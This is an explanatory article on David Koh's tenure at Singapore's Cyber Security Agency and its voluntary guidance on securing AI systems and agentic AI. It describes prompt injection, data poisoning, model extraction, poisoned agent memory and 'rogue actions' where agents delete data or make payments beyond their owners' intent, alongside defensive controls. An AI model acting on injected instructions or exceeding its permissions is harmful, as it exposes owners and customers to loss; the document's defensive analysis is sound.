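# David Koh and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore on Securing AI Systems

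## Who is David Koh, and how did his agency come to work on AI security?

David Koh is a retired Singaporean official who set up the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), the country's national body for cybersecurity, and ran it from 1 April 2015 until 1 July 2026. In his last three years there the agency took up a new subject, the protection of artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack. It began by putting its name to other governments' guidance in November 2023, and it published its own from October 2024. (The Cloud Security Alliance, a US-based industry body, has the same initials and is a different organisation.)

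Koh's record on AI matters because he was also Commissioner of Cybersecurity, the official who can give binding orders to the owners of the computers behind Singapore's power, water, banks and hospitals. His agency's advice on AI therefore came from the same office that writes those owners' rules. In *Retirement and Appointment of Chief Executive of Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information credits him personally with developing the country's approach to AI security. But farewell notices tend to be generous, and the agency issued the guidance under its own name, so it seems safer to treat Koh as the official responsible for it than as its author.

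### From military signals to the Commissioner's office

Koh came to cybersecurity through the armed forces and the defence ministry. His *Speaker* page for Singapore International Cyber Week lists posts as Chief Signals Officer ("signals" means military communications), Director Military Security, Defence Cyber Chief and Deputy Secretary (Technology). He has an engineering degree from King's College London and a master's in public administration from Harvard.

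The agency Koh went on to lead took over existing work. Tan (2015), in *Singapore sets up new cyber security agency*, reported that it would consolidate capabilities then split between the Infocomm Development Authority and the Ministry of Home Affairs. In *Speech by Mr David Koh, Chief Executive of CSA* (2025), given at the agency's tenth-anniversary dinner, Koh said that it "was not created from scratch" and gave much of the credit to a unit of 30 officers in the home affairs ministry who had started to coordinate the country's efforts. When he retired, his permanent secretary thanked him for having built CSA "from the ground up", but Koh's more modest account fits the 2015 report better.

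He became Commissioner in 2018, the year the Cybersecurity Act created the post. From January 2022 to May 2026 he was also the digital ministry's Chief (Digital Security and Technology), and for the last nine months of that period its Chief Quantum Advisor. *Singapore cybersecurity chief David Koh retires* (Lee, 2026) links his work on AI security to these ministry posts, while the official notice lists it among his achievements at CSA. He held the CSA and ministry jobs at the same time, so the difference matters little. Two notable intrusions happened while he was in office: the 2018 breach of SingHealth, a public healthcare group, in which hackers took the personal data of 1.5 million patients, and a 2025 campaign against critical infrastructure by an espionage group known as UNC3886.

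Gwenda Fong succeeded Koh in both posts on 1 July 2026. She had worked at CSA from 2017 to 2022 and helped to draft the Cybersecurity Act.

Koh is still a senior adviser to the ministry and to CSA, and according to Singapore International Cyber Week he "continues to represent Singapore internationally". He also advises Temasek Holdings, the state-owned investment company. On 1 August 2026 he became a professor of practice at the National University of Singapore, where he advises on teaching and research in AI and cybersecurity, according to the NUS School of Computing's *Mr David Koh, Singapore's First Commissioner of Cybersecurity, Joins NUS* (2026). He is also deputy chairman of the board of Ensign InfoSecurity, a cybersecurity firm. His former agency licenses part of that industry, and organisations that follow official advice to test and monitor their AI systems become customers for such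 firms. The Ensign post therefore gives him a commercial interest he did not have as Commissioner, though this is not evidence against anything he says.

### What CSA does, and what the Commissioner can order

CSA is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and the digital ministry manages it, according to CSA's *Who We Are*. Its staff monitor threats, respond to serious incidents, run the national computer emergency response team, write standards and try to build up a local security industry. Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) makes the agency the Commissioner's office and also gives the Commissioner the duty of representing the government abroad on cybersecurity. Signing joint guidance with other countries falls within that duty.

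The strongest powers concern critical information infrastructure (CII), meaning the computer systems that essential services depend on. CSA's *Cybersecurity Act* page lists the sectors as energy, water, banking and finance, healthcare, transport, infocomm, media, security and emergency services, and government. The Commissioner can designate a system as CII, by written notice, only if satisfied that an essential service cannot run continuously without it and that its loss would have a "debilitating effect" on that service in Singapore. The owner has at least 14 days to object and may appeal to the minister. A designation lasts five years, and the Commissioner can extend it.

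From then on the owner has duties. It must:

- hand over details of the system's design, configuration and security when the Commissioner requires them;
- have an approved auditor check its compliance at least every two years;
- carry out a risk assessment every year;
- report incidents, within two hours where it suspects an advanced persistent threat (a skilled, well-resourced and patient attacker, often a state).

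The Commissioner can also issue written directions. An owner who ignores one without reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both, plus a further S$5,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. According to CSA's *Provisions in the Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act to Come Into Force* (2025), the two-hour rule for suspected state-grade attacks took effect on 31 October 2025. Amendments that took effect the same day brought virtual computers under the Act and let the agency regulate systems that are at high risk for a limited time, such as those supporting an election.

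Whether a system counts as CII depends on what relies on it, whatever software it runs. A bank's fraud-detection model comes under these duties if it is part of a designated system. A furniture shop's chatbot almost certainly does not, however poorly the shop protects it. The Commissioner can investigate an attack on the shop, but before an attack the agency can mostly just offer advice, so published guidance on AI has to fill the gap.

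CSA has also hosted Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW) every year since Koh started it in 2016. Governments use the week to do business as much as to give speeches. CSA's *Press Releases* for October 2026 record the launch of a new national cybersecurity strategy, an agreement with India's emergency response team, S$30 million over five years for training in Southeast Asia, and an exercise with Google in which officials and infrastructure operators talked through the risks of autonomous AI agents. At the same event, three months after Koh had left office, K Shanmugam, the Coordinating Minister for National Security, said that Singapore and several other countries had approached frontier AI firms, the companies that build the most capable models, for more transparency and co-operation on threats. His remarks were reported in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms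 on transparency and early warning* (2026).

### AI security and AI safety

CSA works on AI security, which means protecting AI systems, their data and the systems around them from attack, theft and disruption. AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system's own behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in scans. An intruder could slip altered scans into the training data so that the model misses one kind of tumour, which would be a security failure. The model could also miss tumours in younger women because the hospital's archive held too few of their scans. That would be a safety failure, with no attacker involved. The patient is no better off in the second case, but the remedies differ, because access controls and integrity checks help against the intruder but don't supply the missing scans. Guidance that the Australian Signals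 Directorate (2025) led, and that CSA co-signed, lists both problems side by side and marks low-quality or biased data as "not an intentional attack".

Another agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does much of Singapore's AI safety work. In October 2026 it announced a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI. This work overlaps with security. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) presented IMDA's package as addressing both safety and cybersecurity, and cited among the risks behind it unauthorised access to sensitive information, which would also fall within a security agency's remit.

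### Singapore's seal on other countries' guidance

CSA's first joint publication on AI security, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, came out on 27 November 2023. The UK National Cyber Security Centre led the work and published it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The opening page lists 23 agencies from 18 countries, including CSA, the only one from Southeast Asia. Seventeen companies and research bodies contributed, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 page on the guidelines describes them as the first of their kind "to be agreed globally".

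The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages. In secure design, the developer works out who might attack the system and how, asks whether AI is the right tool for the task, and limits the actions that an AI component can trigger, such as changing files. In secure development, the developer secures the supply chain, treating any outside model as untrusted code until someone has checked it, and keeps records of data, models and prompts. In secure deployment, the developer protects the model from theft, including copying through repeated queries, prepares for incidents, and releases the system only after security tests such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Secure operation and maintenance involves logging, monitoring, managing updates and sharing lessons learned. CSA's later documents keep this lifecycle approach, which means managing security at every stage instead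 of hardening only the model.

AI systems face some threats that ordinary software does not. The guidelines group these as adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that distort a model's outputs or extract information from it. They give two examples. One is data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data or user feedback. The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material a language model reads to divert it from its task. The web edition from the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) places tests for safety and fairness "out of scope", though it also describes cybersecurity as a necessary precondition for safety.

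The main readers are providers of AI systems, including companies that build a product on a model they access through another firm's interface. The argument is that providers should take responsibility for security further down the chain, because users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks themselves. Providers should also make the most secure setting the default. Where they cannot remove a risk, they should tell users what they are accepting and how to use the component securely. I find this argument sound, but it gives comparatively little help to the organisation that buys an AI system and has to run it.

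 That organisation, the system owner, became the main reader of CSA's own Guidelines a year later.

Co-sealing means that an agency lets its name and emblem appear on guidance that another country's agency led. Accounts of Singapore's part differ slightly. ISCA, the country's accountancy body, republished a government statement that CSA had "contributed to, and co-sealed" the text. CSA's own notice, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), more plainly describes the text as a UK-led product that CSA and others endorsed.

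The seal commits an agency to almost nothing legally. Mondaq's *UK and US Joint AI Cybersecurity by Design Guidelines* points out that the guidelines are voluntary, and the agencies provide them "as is" and disclaim liability for loss. The seal doesn't bind a Singaporean power company either. To do that, the Commissioner would have to put the same measures into a code of practice or a written direction under the Act. But CSA could hardly advise against secure defaults at home after endorsing them in front of 17 other countries.

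Three later pieces of joint AI guidance also list CSA of Singapore. The first came out in January 2024, two months after the guidelines, and was developed by Australia's cyber security centre with 14 other agencies. According to CSA's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) page, it is meant to help organisations use AI systems securely, whether they host the systems themselves or rely on a third party.

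In February 2025, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* for the AI summit in Paris. Agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it, including Singapore's, but no US agency did. It advises matching an AI system's autonomy to the risk, with a human check where necessary, and limiting the use of AI to automate critical actions on other systems. Its reading list includes the Guidelines that CSA had published four months earlier, so by then Singapore and other governments were citing each other's work.

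The most recent is the Australian-led supply chain guidance, first published in October 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised and expanded it in March 2026 with seven co-sealing agencies, including CSA. It addresses the risk that a ready-made model file downloaded from the internet can contain malicious code that runs when a user loads it. Security checks on popular sharing platforms have missed such files. The guidance recommends file formats that cannot execute code, quarantine for outside data, and an inventory of each system's components. It refers readers to the November 2023 guidelines for wider advice on developing AI.

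## What do the 2024 Guidelines and Companion Guide ask of organisations that run AI?

CSA published its own guidance, the *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*, on 15 October 2024, during SICW. The Guidelines make 14 recommendations in 19 pages, and the separate Companion Guide lists practical measures for carrying them out. Both are voluntary and written for system owners, whom CSA urges to build security in from the start and keep managing it until they retire the system.

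### The threats

CSA treats AI as a type of software, with the usual weaknesses of software and some of its own. It calls the usual ones classical risks:

- Supply chain attack: someone tampers with a component, such as a dataset, a model or a code library, before the owner receives it.
- Intrusion: someone gains unauthorised access through a flaw in the model or in the computers it runs on.
- Loss of service: a cloud service or data centre goes down, through an attack or otherwise, and everything that depends on the AI stops too.

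Adversarial machine learning covers attacks on the model and its data:

- Data poisoning: the attacker corrupts the training data.
- Evasion: the attacker crafts an input that a trained model will misjudge.
- Inference: the attacker probes the model to learn about its training data, for instance whether one person's record was in it.
- Extraction: the attacker queries the model many times and uses the answers to build a copy.

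Ordinary defences do less against adversarial attacks. A fraudster can try to evade a bank's fraud detector without breaking in. He submits a payment, as any customer can, and adjusts the next one if the bank blocks it. But CSA says its advice comes on top of ordinary security, such as multi-factor authentication and giving each user only the access they need. An owner who shares one administrator password should fix that before worrying about poisoned data.

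### Five stages and 14 recommendations

The lifecycle approach makes sense because threats reach an AI system at different times. Poisoning happens before the model is finished, extraction happens after its release, and careless disposal can leak training data years later. Owners also return to earlier stages whenever they retrain or redesign a system, so earlier checks may no longer hold. CSA suggests assessing the risks of AI systems more often than those of conventional software, both for this reason and because models learn their behaviour from data instead of following fixed rules.

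| Stage | What CSA recommends |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | 1. Teach staff and leaders about AI security risks. 2. Carry out a security risk assessment. |
| Development | 3. Secure the supply chain. 4. Weigh security when choosing a model. 5. Identify, track and protect AI assets. 6. Secure the development environment. |
| Deployment | 7. Secure the infrastructure the system runs on. 8. Prepare for incidents. 9. Release the system only after security checks. |
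| Operations and maintenance | 10. Monitor inputs. 11. Monitor outputs and behaviour. 12. Manage the risks of updates and continuous learning. 13. Give people a way to report vulnerabilities. |
| End of life | 14. Dispose of data and models securely. |

The last stage has no counterpart in the 2023 joint guidelines, whose main readers are providers.

The planning advice is meant to ensure that whoever decides to adopt AI understands the risks, so CSA wants senior leaders trained as well as developers.

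For the development stage, CSA warns that any outside component can introduce a weakness, such as malware in a model file. It suggests keeping inventories of software components, checking code and searching vulnerability databases. It counts prompts and logs among the assets to protect, since they can also hold sensitive data. The development environment needs care because it holds both the training data and the model, so an intruder could steal either one or poison the data.

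The supply chain advice is hard to follow for an owner who rents a model and can't inspect it. Wong Onn Chee co-leads the Singapore chapter of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. In slides from January 2025, he wrote that users of closed models are "at the mercy" of the vendor (OWASP, 2025). CSA partly allows for this by accepting that owners may manage supplier risks in other ways when a supplier doesn't meet recognised standards.

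CSA asks organisations to have incident plans at deployment because failures range from a malfunctioning chatbot to a disruption of critical infrastructure. The checks before release protect the organisation's reputation as well as its users.

CSA's monitoring advice matters to buyers of AI because an outside provider may not log what users type, for privacy reasons. An owner who keeps no logs may then have nothing to investigate after an attack. Monitoring outputs can reveal an intrusion or data drift, which is when incoming data stop resembling what the model learned from. Updates need to be reviewed because new data or a new model can change the system's behaviour. CSA also wants users to have a way to report problems, since they sometimes notice ones that monitoring misses.

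The Guidelines make a single recommendation on disposal. A retired model may still hold traces of confidential training data, and a copy left on a forgotten server would remain vulnerable to inference attacks.

### How the Companion Guide works

CSA compiled the Companion Guide with AI and cybersecurity practitioners and calls it "a community-driven resource". Loh Chee Keong, the agency's lead consultant for AI security, presented it at the same January 2025 meeting as Wong. According to his slides in OWASP's file, the guide contains 51 "treatment controls", or protective measures, for decision makers, developers and security teams to adapt to their own threats. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), a law firm's summary of the consultation draft, describes a checklist for each stage of the lifecycle, with worked examples.

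Each control has a number that links it to one of the 14 recommendations. Control 2.1.2, for example, covers getting data, models and code libraries from trusted sources, and falls under securing the supply chain. The owner marks each control as applied, not applied or not applicable, and notes how the organisation carried it out. An auditor or a new manager can follow this record, though marking a control as applied doesn't prove that it works.

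CSA relies on other organisations' catalogues of threats. The main one is ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It draws on real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. The Guidelines reproduce the ATLAS matrix in an annex. It lists 14 aims that an attacker might have, from reconnaissance to final impact, and the known techniques for each. Some of these are ordinary hacking techniques and others are specific to AI. Prompt injection appears under four aims, including gaining entry and avoiding detection, so an owner who guards against it only as a way in may have missed its other uses. The other catalogues are OWASP's "Top 10" lists for machine learning and generative AI.

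CSA promised in 2024 to keep both documents up to date, but in January 2026 its page for them still bore the original date and showed no revision. The catalogues had changed by then. The OWASP list for language models that Wong presented in January 2025 already had new entries, including one on weaknesses in how systems store and retrieve documents. CSA made its larger change in a separate text, the Addendum on AI agents, released on 17 June 2026 according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026).

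### A chatbot in four steps

CSA reduces the risk assessment to four steps: assess the risks, prioritise them, put protections in place, and judge the remaining, or residual, risk. Loh told his audience that an organisation's existing risk framework can handle every step except choosing the protections, so most of the new work is in that step.

His example was a chatbot that looks up passages in a set of documents before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents come from official websites, and a cloud provider supplies the model by subscription. The protections below come from Loh's slides, but the ranking of risks and the final judgement were added for illustration.

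Suppose a public agency runs a chatbot to answer questions about its services. Its staff identify three main risks. The chatbot's model or documents might come from a compromised source, a user might inject prompts that make it ignore its instructions, and someone might flood it with requests until it stops responding.

The staff then rank these risks. The documents are already public, so a leak would do little damage, and if the chatbot goes down people can still use the website. But a false answer under the agency's name could cause someone to lose a benefit they are entitled to. The staff therefore rank prompt injection first, then the compromised source, then the flood of requests.

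The example uses several layers of protection against prompt injection. The developers write a system prompt, standing instructions that keep the model within bounds. They test the chatbot before release with routine questions, problematic inputs and complex questions in its subject area. A gateway in front of the model filters out suspicious requests, and a manager regularly checks the logs for odd answers. To address the other two risks, the owner uses trusted sources, records them in a document called a model card, and limits the rate of requests.

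The system prompt is probably the weakest of these. Loh's table lists it under "model hardening", but Wong, in slides from the same evening, advises against using a system prompt as a security control at all. An owner would be better off relying more on the gateway.

Some risk would remain. In Loh's table, the manager looks for injections that got past the guardrails, but by the time she finds one, a user has already read the answer. The agency might accept that risk for questions about opening hours, provided each answer links to the official page. If it later connected the chatbot to citizens' personal records, a successful injection could expose those records, and the agency would have to add protections or drop the idea. The risk would differ even though the software was the same, which is a fair reason to make the owner assess it as well as the developer.

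### Consultation and reception

CSA consulted the public on drafts of both documents from 31 July to 15 September 2024. It received 28 submissions from technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations, according to CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The agency says they made the advice clearer and brought it closer to international standards, but gives no examples. The draft that Baker McKenzie summarised already had the same five stages as the final text and left out the same subjects.

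Other governments and researchers have taken notice of the two CSA documents. The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to write a guide to its voluntary code on AI cybersecurity. The resulting *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists both documents among its references. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites the Guidelines. The OECD's database of AI policies has included an entry titled *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2026) since May 2026, but a national contact point submitted it, so it is little evidence of interest from abroad.

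These are all citations, so they show that specialists know the Guidelines, but not that any hospital or bank runs its AI differently because of them.

### What the Guidelines leave out

CSA excludes AI safety, fairness, transparency and inclusion from the Guidelines. It also excludes the use of AI in attacks, such as AI-enabled malware, disinformation and deepfake scams. An organisation could therefore follow all 14 recommendations and still run a system that treats people unfairly, or lose money to a deepfake scam.

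On safety, CSA says the Guidelines complement other measures and don't replace them. This seems reasonable for a security agency, particularly as IMDA works on safety. Sotiropoulos similarly puts misuse of AI out of scope, but notes that human oversight, logging and rate limits help against it. In practice, security and safety overlap. CSA tells owners to watch for faults in a model's outputs "whether caused by adversarial attacks or otherwise", and a hospital that did so might well find that its model was missing tumours in younger women. The OECD entry tags the Guidelines "AI Safety", although its summary states that they don't cover safety.

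Leaving out AI-enabled attacks is easier to defend, because a deepfake caller can defraud a company that owns no AI. Advice on such attacks belongs with general cybersecurity, where CSA has addressed them. *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in March 2026 that simulated AI-enabled scam calls, and a letter about frontier AI that the Commissioner sent to all CII owners two months later.

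The scope statement also excludes "cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems", which is harder to justify. Read literally, this would exclude an AI coding assistant that writes a security hole into a company's website without anyone having attacked the assistant. Yet the introduction to the same document warns that adopting AI can introduce risks to an organisation's other systems. An owner can't easily tell whether the coding assistant is in scope, even though coding assistants are one of the most common ways businesses use AI.

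### Should the advice be compulsory?

CSA says it does not prescribe controls because uses of AI differ too much for one set of rules and the field is changing quickly. The obvious objection is that the organisations that most need voluntary guidance are the least likely to follow it.

The first reason, the variety of uses, is a good argument against prescribing detailed controls, but not against all requirements. A rule strict enough for a hospital's diagnostic model would be absurd for a shop's chatbot. Loh's slides mention draft Chinese requirements that prescribe security measures and set thresholds, but those apply only to providers of generative AI, a much narrower group than everyone who runs an AI system. CSA could still have required every owner of a sensitive system to assess its risks and keep logs, and left the choice of controls open.

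The argument based on how fast the field changes looks weaker now that CSA has started writing AI requirements of its own. CSA runs two certification schemes for organisations. Cyber Essentials covers basic protections for those with few resources, and the Cyber Trust mark is for those with more to protect. In April 2025, six months after the Guidelines, CSA announced that both would now cover AI (*CSA's Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include Cloud Security*, 2025).

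The Cyber Essentials text, CSA's *CSA Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), uses the word "shall" for requirements that an organisation must meet to get the certificate. Where AI is within the scope of certification, the organisation must:

- list every AI tool or service its staff use, including free public ones;
- record which data go into its AI tools and which data come out of the main ones;
- judge whether a leak of the input data would do harm;
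- check the integrity of inputs and outputs, including for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact);
- control what staff may enter into public AI tools.

This is close to the Guidelines' advice on tracking assets and monitoring, but the language is firmer, so CSA evidently thinks some AI requirements are settled enough to audit. The check for hallucinations also extends slightly into safety, since a model can make things up without being attacked. More than 800 organisations had at least one Cyber Essentials certificate by early 2026, but that total doesn't show how many have certificates that cover AI.

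### Does the Cyber Trust mark make any of it binding?

The marks are also voluntary for most organisations, but no longer for CII owners. In March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *CSA to Raise Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Information Infrastructure Owners* (2026) announced that these owners, their auditors and some licensed cybersecurity firms would have to meet the requirements of the Cyber Trust mark. Owners need the highest of the mark's five tiers for the systems that support their business outside the designated CII, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore outlines wholistic plan to strengthen cybersecurity framework*. The duty is now in the 2026 Code of Practice for CII. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* reports that existing owners have until 31 December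 2027 to comply and can use an equivalent certification instead.

New Cyber Trust mark certificates follow the 2025 edition, which covers AI. The 2022 edition, which did not, went out of use in February 2026, according to CSA's *Certification for the Cyber Trust mark*. Under the 2025 edition, organisations work through risk scenarios, including one in which an attacker manipulates a language model with malicious prompts. An independent assessor audits the organisation every year, checking both its paperwork and whether its measures work.

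It is less certain that every CII owner must have its AI assessed. CSA treats AI security as one of four "pillars", alongside classical, cloud and operational technology security (for systems that control physical equipment). Its certification page shows that it appoints certification bodies and offers subsidies separately for each pillar. An applicant for Cyber Essentials needs to include only one pillar, and the AI clauses apply only if it includes AI. If Cyber Trust works the same way, an owner could meet the deadline with a certificate that doesn't cover AI. In June 2026 CSA described the expanded marks as having "mandatory cloud and AI security requirements", which could mean that the requirements apply to every applicant or only to those that include the cloud and AI pillars.

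On either reading, the Guidelines stay voluntary. The binding force comes from the mark's own clauses, some of which set similar requirements. The Cyber Essentials text lists 25 publications consulted, including another Singaporean agency's playbook on language models but not the Guidelines. The mark also does not cover the most critical AI. If a power company puts a model inside a designated control system, its existing duties under the Cybersecurity Act cover that system, and the Cyber Trust duty applies to the company's other systems.

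## How does CSA's advice change when the AI can act on its own?

CSA extended its 2024 advice to agentic AI, which plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human direction. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, announced a draft Addendum at SICW on 22 October 2025, according to CSA's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025). The final version came out on 17 June 2026, two weeks before Koh retired.

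An agent combines a language model with tools, a memory and sometimes other agents. If someone tricks a language model into recommending a bad flight, the traveller can ignore the recommendation, but an agent with access to a booking system and a company card can buy the ticket. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives much the same reason for the new advice, which is that agents can do more harm because of their capabilities and the tools and data they can reach.

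The Addendum is mainly concerned with rogue actions, in which an agent does something its owner did not intend and would not allow, and with the disclosure of sensitive data. Rogue actions make it hard to separate security from safety. An agent can delete a customer database because it was attacked or because it misread its task, and the same limit on its permissions would prevent the deletion in either case.

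CSA's measures for agents are voluntary (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and owners are meant to use them with the 2024 documents. This gives owners much more to read, since comments on the draft cite its page 85, making it more than four times as long as the Guidelines.

### Assessing an agent

The Addendum mostly expands the first part of CSA's four-step risk assessment. The owner maps the agent's workflow, works out how much autonomy it has, lists its capabilities, and then chooses controls.

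The workflow map marks each point where information enters, where the model makes a decision and where a tool acts on that decision. The owner can then use taint tracing, labelling data from untrusted sources as "tainted" and following everything they influence. An email from a stranger is tainted, and so is the agent's summary of it. Tainted data become dangerous when they reach a tool that can do damage, such as one that makes payments.

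For autonomy, CSA uses four levels from NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, published by the chip company:

- Level 0: one request goes to one model, which returns one answer.
- Level 1: the system makes several calls to models or tools, always in the same order.
- Level 2: the model chooses between routes, but only at points the developer has fixed in advance.
- Level 3: the model decides what to do next, which tools to use and when it has finished, and it can revise its own plan.

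The levels matter because they determine how much of the system's behaviour an owner can check beforehand. A Level 1 system has one route to examine. A Level 2 system with five yes-or-no decisions can have up to 32 routes, which are tedious but possible to check. A Level 3 agent can repeat steps any number of times, so nobody can list every route, and the owner has to concentrate on protecting the tools those routes lead to. NVIDIA is particularly concerned about prompt injection. The language models inside most agents are still vulnerable to it if untrusted data can reach them.

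Autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk, though. A Level 1 system that pays invoices can do much more harm than a Level 3 agent that tidies a folder of test files. CSA therefore also asks owners to list what the agent can do, using three categories from a framework developed at Singapore's Government Technology Agency and set out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025). Cognitive capabilities include planning and delegating work to other agents. Interaction capabilities let the agent deal with the outside world, for instance by searching the internet or making a business transaction. Operational capabilities let it run code, change files or manage computer systems.

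### Controls for agents

Limiting agency is probably the most useful of the controls. The owner gives an agent only the tools and permissions its task requires, so an agent that reads invoices cannot also pay them. Even an attacker who has completely fooled the model can't make it use a tool it doesn't have.

CSA also wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from that of the employee it works for. An agent that uses an employee's login can open everything the employee can, and the logs won't show which of them did so. A separate identity also lets the owner block a misbehaving agent without locking out the employee.

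Segmented environments limit how far damage spreads. A coding agent might work on a copy of a company's software, on a machine with no connection to the live version. If the agent deletes everything, the company restores the copy.

A person should approve an agent's decision before it takes any action with serious consequences. But people get tired of reviewing requests. An employee who receives 400 a day and spends one minute on each will need more than six and a half hours, and will probably start to approve them by habit. OWASP's list of threats to agents, which the Addendum draws on, includes overwhelming the human in the loop. Approval works best when the owner reserves it for a few decisions that are hard to reverse.

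Monitoring must also be faster, because checking the logs afterwards, as in the 2024 chatbot example, is too slow for an agent that can move money. According to CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2025), the draft recommended sending an agent's calls to other systems through a central gateway, passing the records to the security team, and being able to revoke the agent's access when something looks wrong.

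Most of these controls restrict what surrounds the model and do little to the model itself. CSA seems to assume that some attacks on the model will succeed, which is sensible because defences against prompt injection are unreliable.

The Addendum has control sections for four of the five lifecycle stages but none for end of life. The 2024 recommendation on disposal still applies, but it concerns data and models. A retired agent can also leave behind accounts, access keys and permissions on other companies' services, and an intruder can use any key that still works. An owner who gave the agent its own identity can close that identity fairly easily, but a short section telling owners to do so would have helped.

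### Opening a bank account

CSA illustrates its method with agents that help write code, onboard clients and detect fraud. The scope statement in the 2024 Guidelines left it unclear whether CSA's advice covers coding assistants, and the first example removes some of that doubt.

Suppose a bank gives an agent most of the work of client onboarding, which means checking and accepting new customers. The bank, its risks and its safeguards are illustrative, but the order of work is CSA's.

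| Step in the workflow | Capability | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the applicant's documents | Interaction | Instructions hidden in a document divert the agent | Treat the documents as untrusted and extract only set fields, such as name and address |
| Look the applicant up in outside records | Interaction | A compromised source returns a false result | Use approved sources and log each reply |
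| Rate the applicant's risk | Cognitive | Details from an earlier case distort the rating | Clear the agent's memory between applicants |
| Create a record and open the account | Operational | The agent accepts a fraudster, or reads other customers' files | Let the agent's identity create records but not read existing ones, and have staff approve doubtful cases |
| Write to the applicant | Interaction | The message reveals another person's data | Use a fixed template and check messages before they go out |

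Taint tracing shows which of these risks matters most. The documents come from strangers, and the bank can't refuse them because the system exists to accept strangers as customers. Whatever the agent takes from those documents influences the rating and then the decision to open an account. The bank therefore needs a check between the rating and the account, because a check only at the start would miss anything that went wrong after it.

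The bank would save little by using an agent if a person had to approve every new account, so it might send staff only the applications whose documents disagree with outside records. Staff should also review a random sample of the applications that look clean, because a careful fraudster would make sure the documents matched the records.

The bank also has to decide how much autonomy the agent needs. At Level 2, the model could choose at fixed points whether to ask for another document or refer the case to staff. At Level 3, it could decide for itself that the records check was unnecessary, which a bank is unlikely to want. Working through the levels may persuade an owner to choose a less autonomous design, which is likely to be cheaper than controlling a more autonomous one.

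### Why ordinary security is not enough

Within two days of the draft Addendum, CSA and FAR.AI, a US non-profit that researches AI safety, published a discussion paper, also titled *Securing Agentic AI* (2025). They argue that conventional controls are "necessary but not sufficient" for agents.

The controls are necessary because an agent still runs on ordinary computers with ordinary passwords. But many of them work by checking that the requester has permission, and a hijacked agent usually does. An access rule that keeps outsiders from opening a company's payroll file won't stop the payroll agent from opening it if an attacker emails the agent instructions to do so. Attackers can also plant false entries in an agent's memory, which can affect later tasks, or use one compromised agent to mislead others that rely on it.

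CSA and FAR.AI survey existing frameworks and identify open problems that they think deserve more investment. They want coordinated technical, operational and policy work to turn high-level ideas into practical safeguards. Taint tracing, for example, is simple in principle, but a language model mixes everything it reads, so it can be hard to tell which input led to which action.

*Securing Agentic AI* also calls security a shared responsibility of developers, vendors, enterprises, users, regulators and researchers. That is true, but an owner with a limited budget needs to know which parts are its own job. Clarification of this was one of the main requests in the consultation on the Addendum.

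### What businesses asked for

The consultation ran until 31 December 2025. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, responded in a letter to Koh, *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025). The chamber welcomed the draft and particularly valued the confirmation that the guidance was not mandatory.

AmChamSG's questions were mostly about how to carry out the advice. It asked how a company could identify tainted data without building expensive new systems, and how much weight to give taint tracing relative to other controls. CSA had called for "adequate human oversight", and AmChamSG asked what counts as adequate when a decision is irreversible or when agents act faster than people can follow. It also asked for a reference to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. On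 personal data, it suggested using existing cyber trust certifications instead of creating new requirements for agents.

The question about oversight is the hardest to answer. CSA could give examples, such as requiring approval for any payment above a certain amount, but the right amount would differ between a bank and a shop. An owner could at least measure whether reviewers ever refuse a request, because if they approve everything, either the agent is very good or the reviewers aren't really checking.

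CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, noted that some of CSA's measures are impractical for customers who use an agent hosted by another company. CSA had already acknowledged this in its draft, and advised such customers to ask the vendor better questions, test the system by simulating attacks, and have someone formally accept the remaining risk. CrowdStrike asked CSA to add a checklist of what customers should expect from vendors, with examples of which controls each side is responsible for. It also suggested a baseline set of controls, with an enhanced set for agents that have more autonomy or could do more damage. Both ideas would help a small firm that has neither the time to work through a long catalogue of controls nor the bargaining power to question a large vendor.

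CrowdStrike sells a security platform and stood to gain from three of its other requests. It asked CSA to mention a new class of products for monitoring AI behaviour, to recognise "unified data layers" that collect security records in one place, and to present security teams that use AI agents as a model for others. It also asked CSA to keep its core guidance product-neutral, which is slightly at odds with those three requests.

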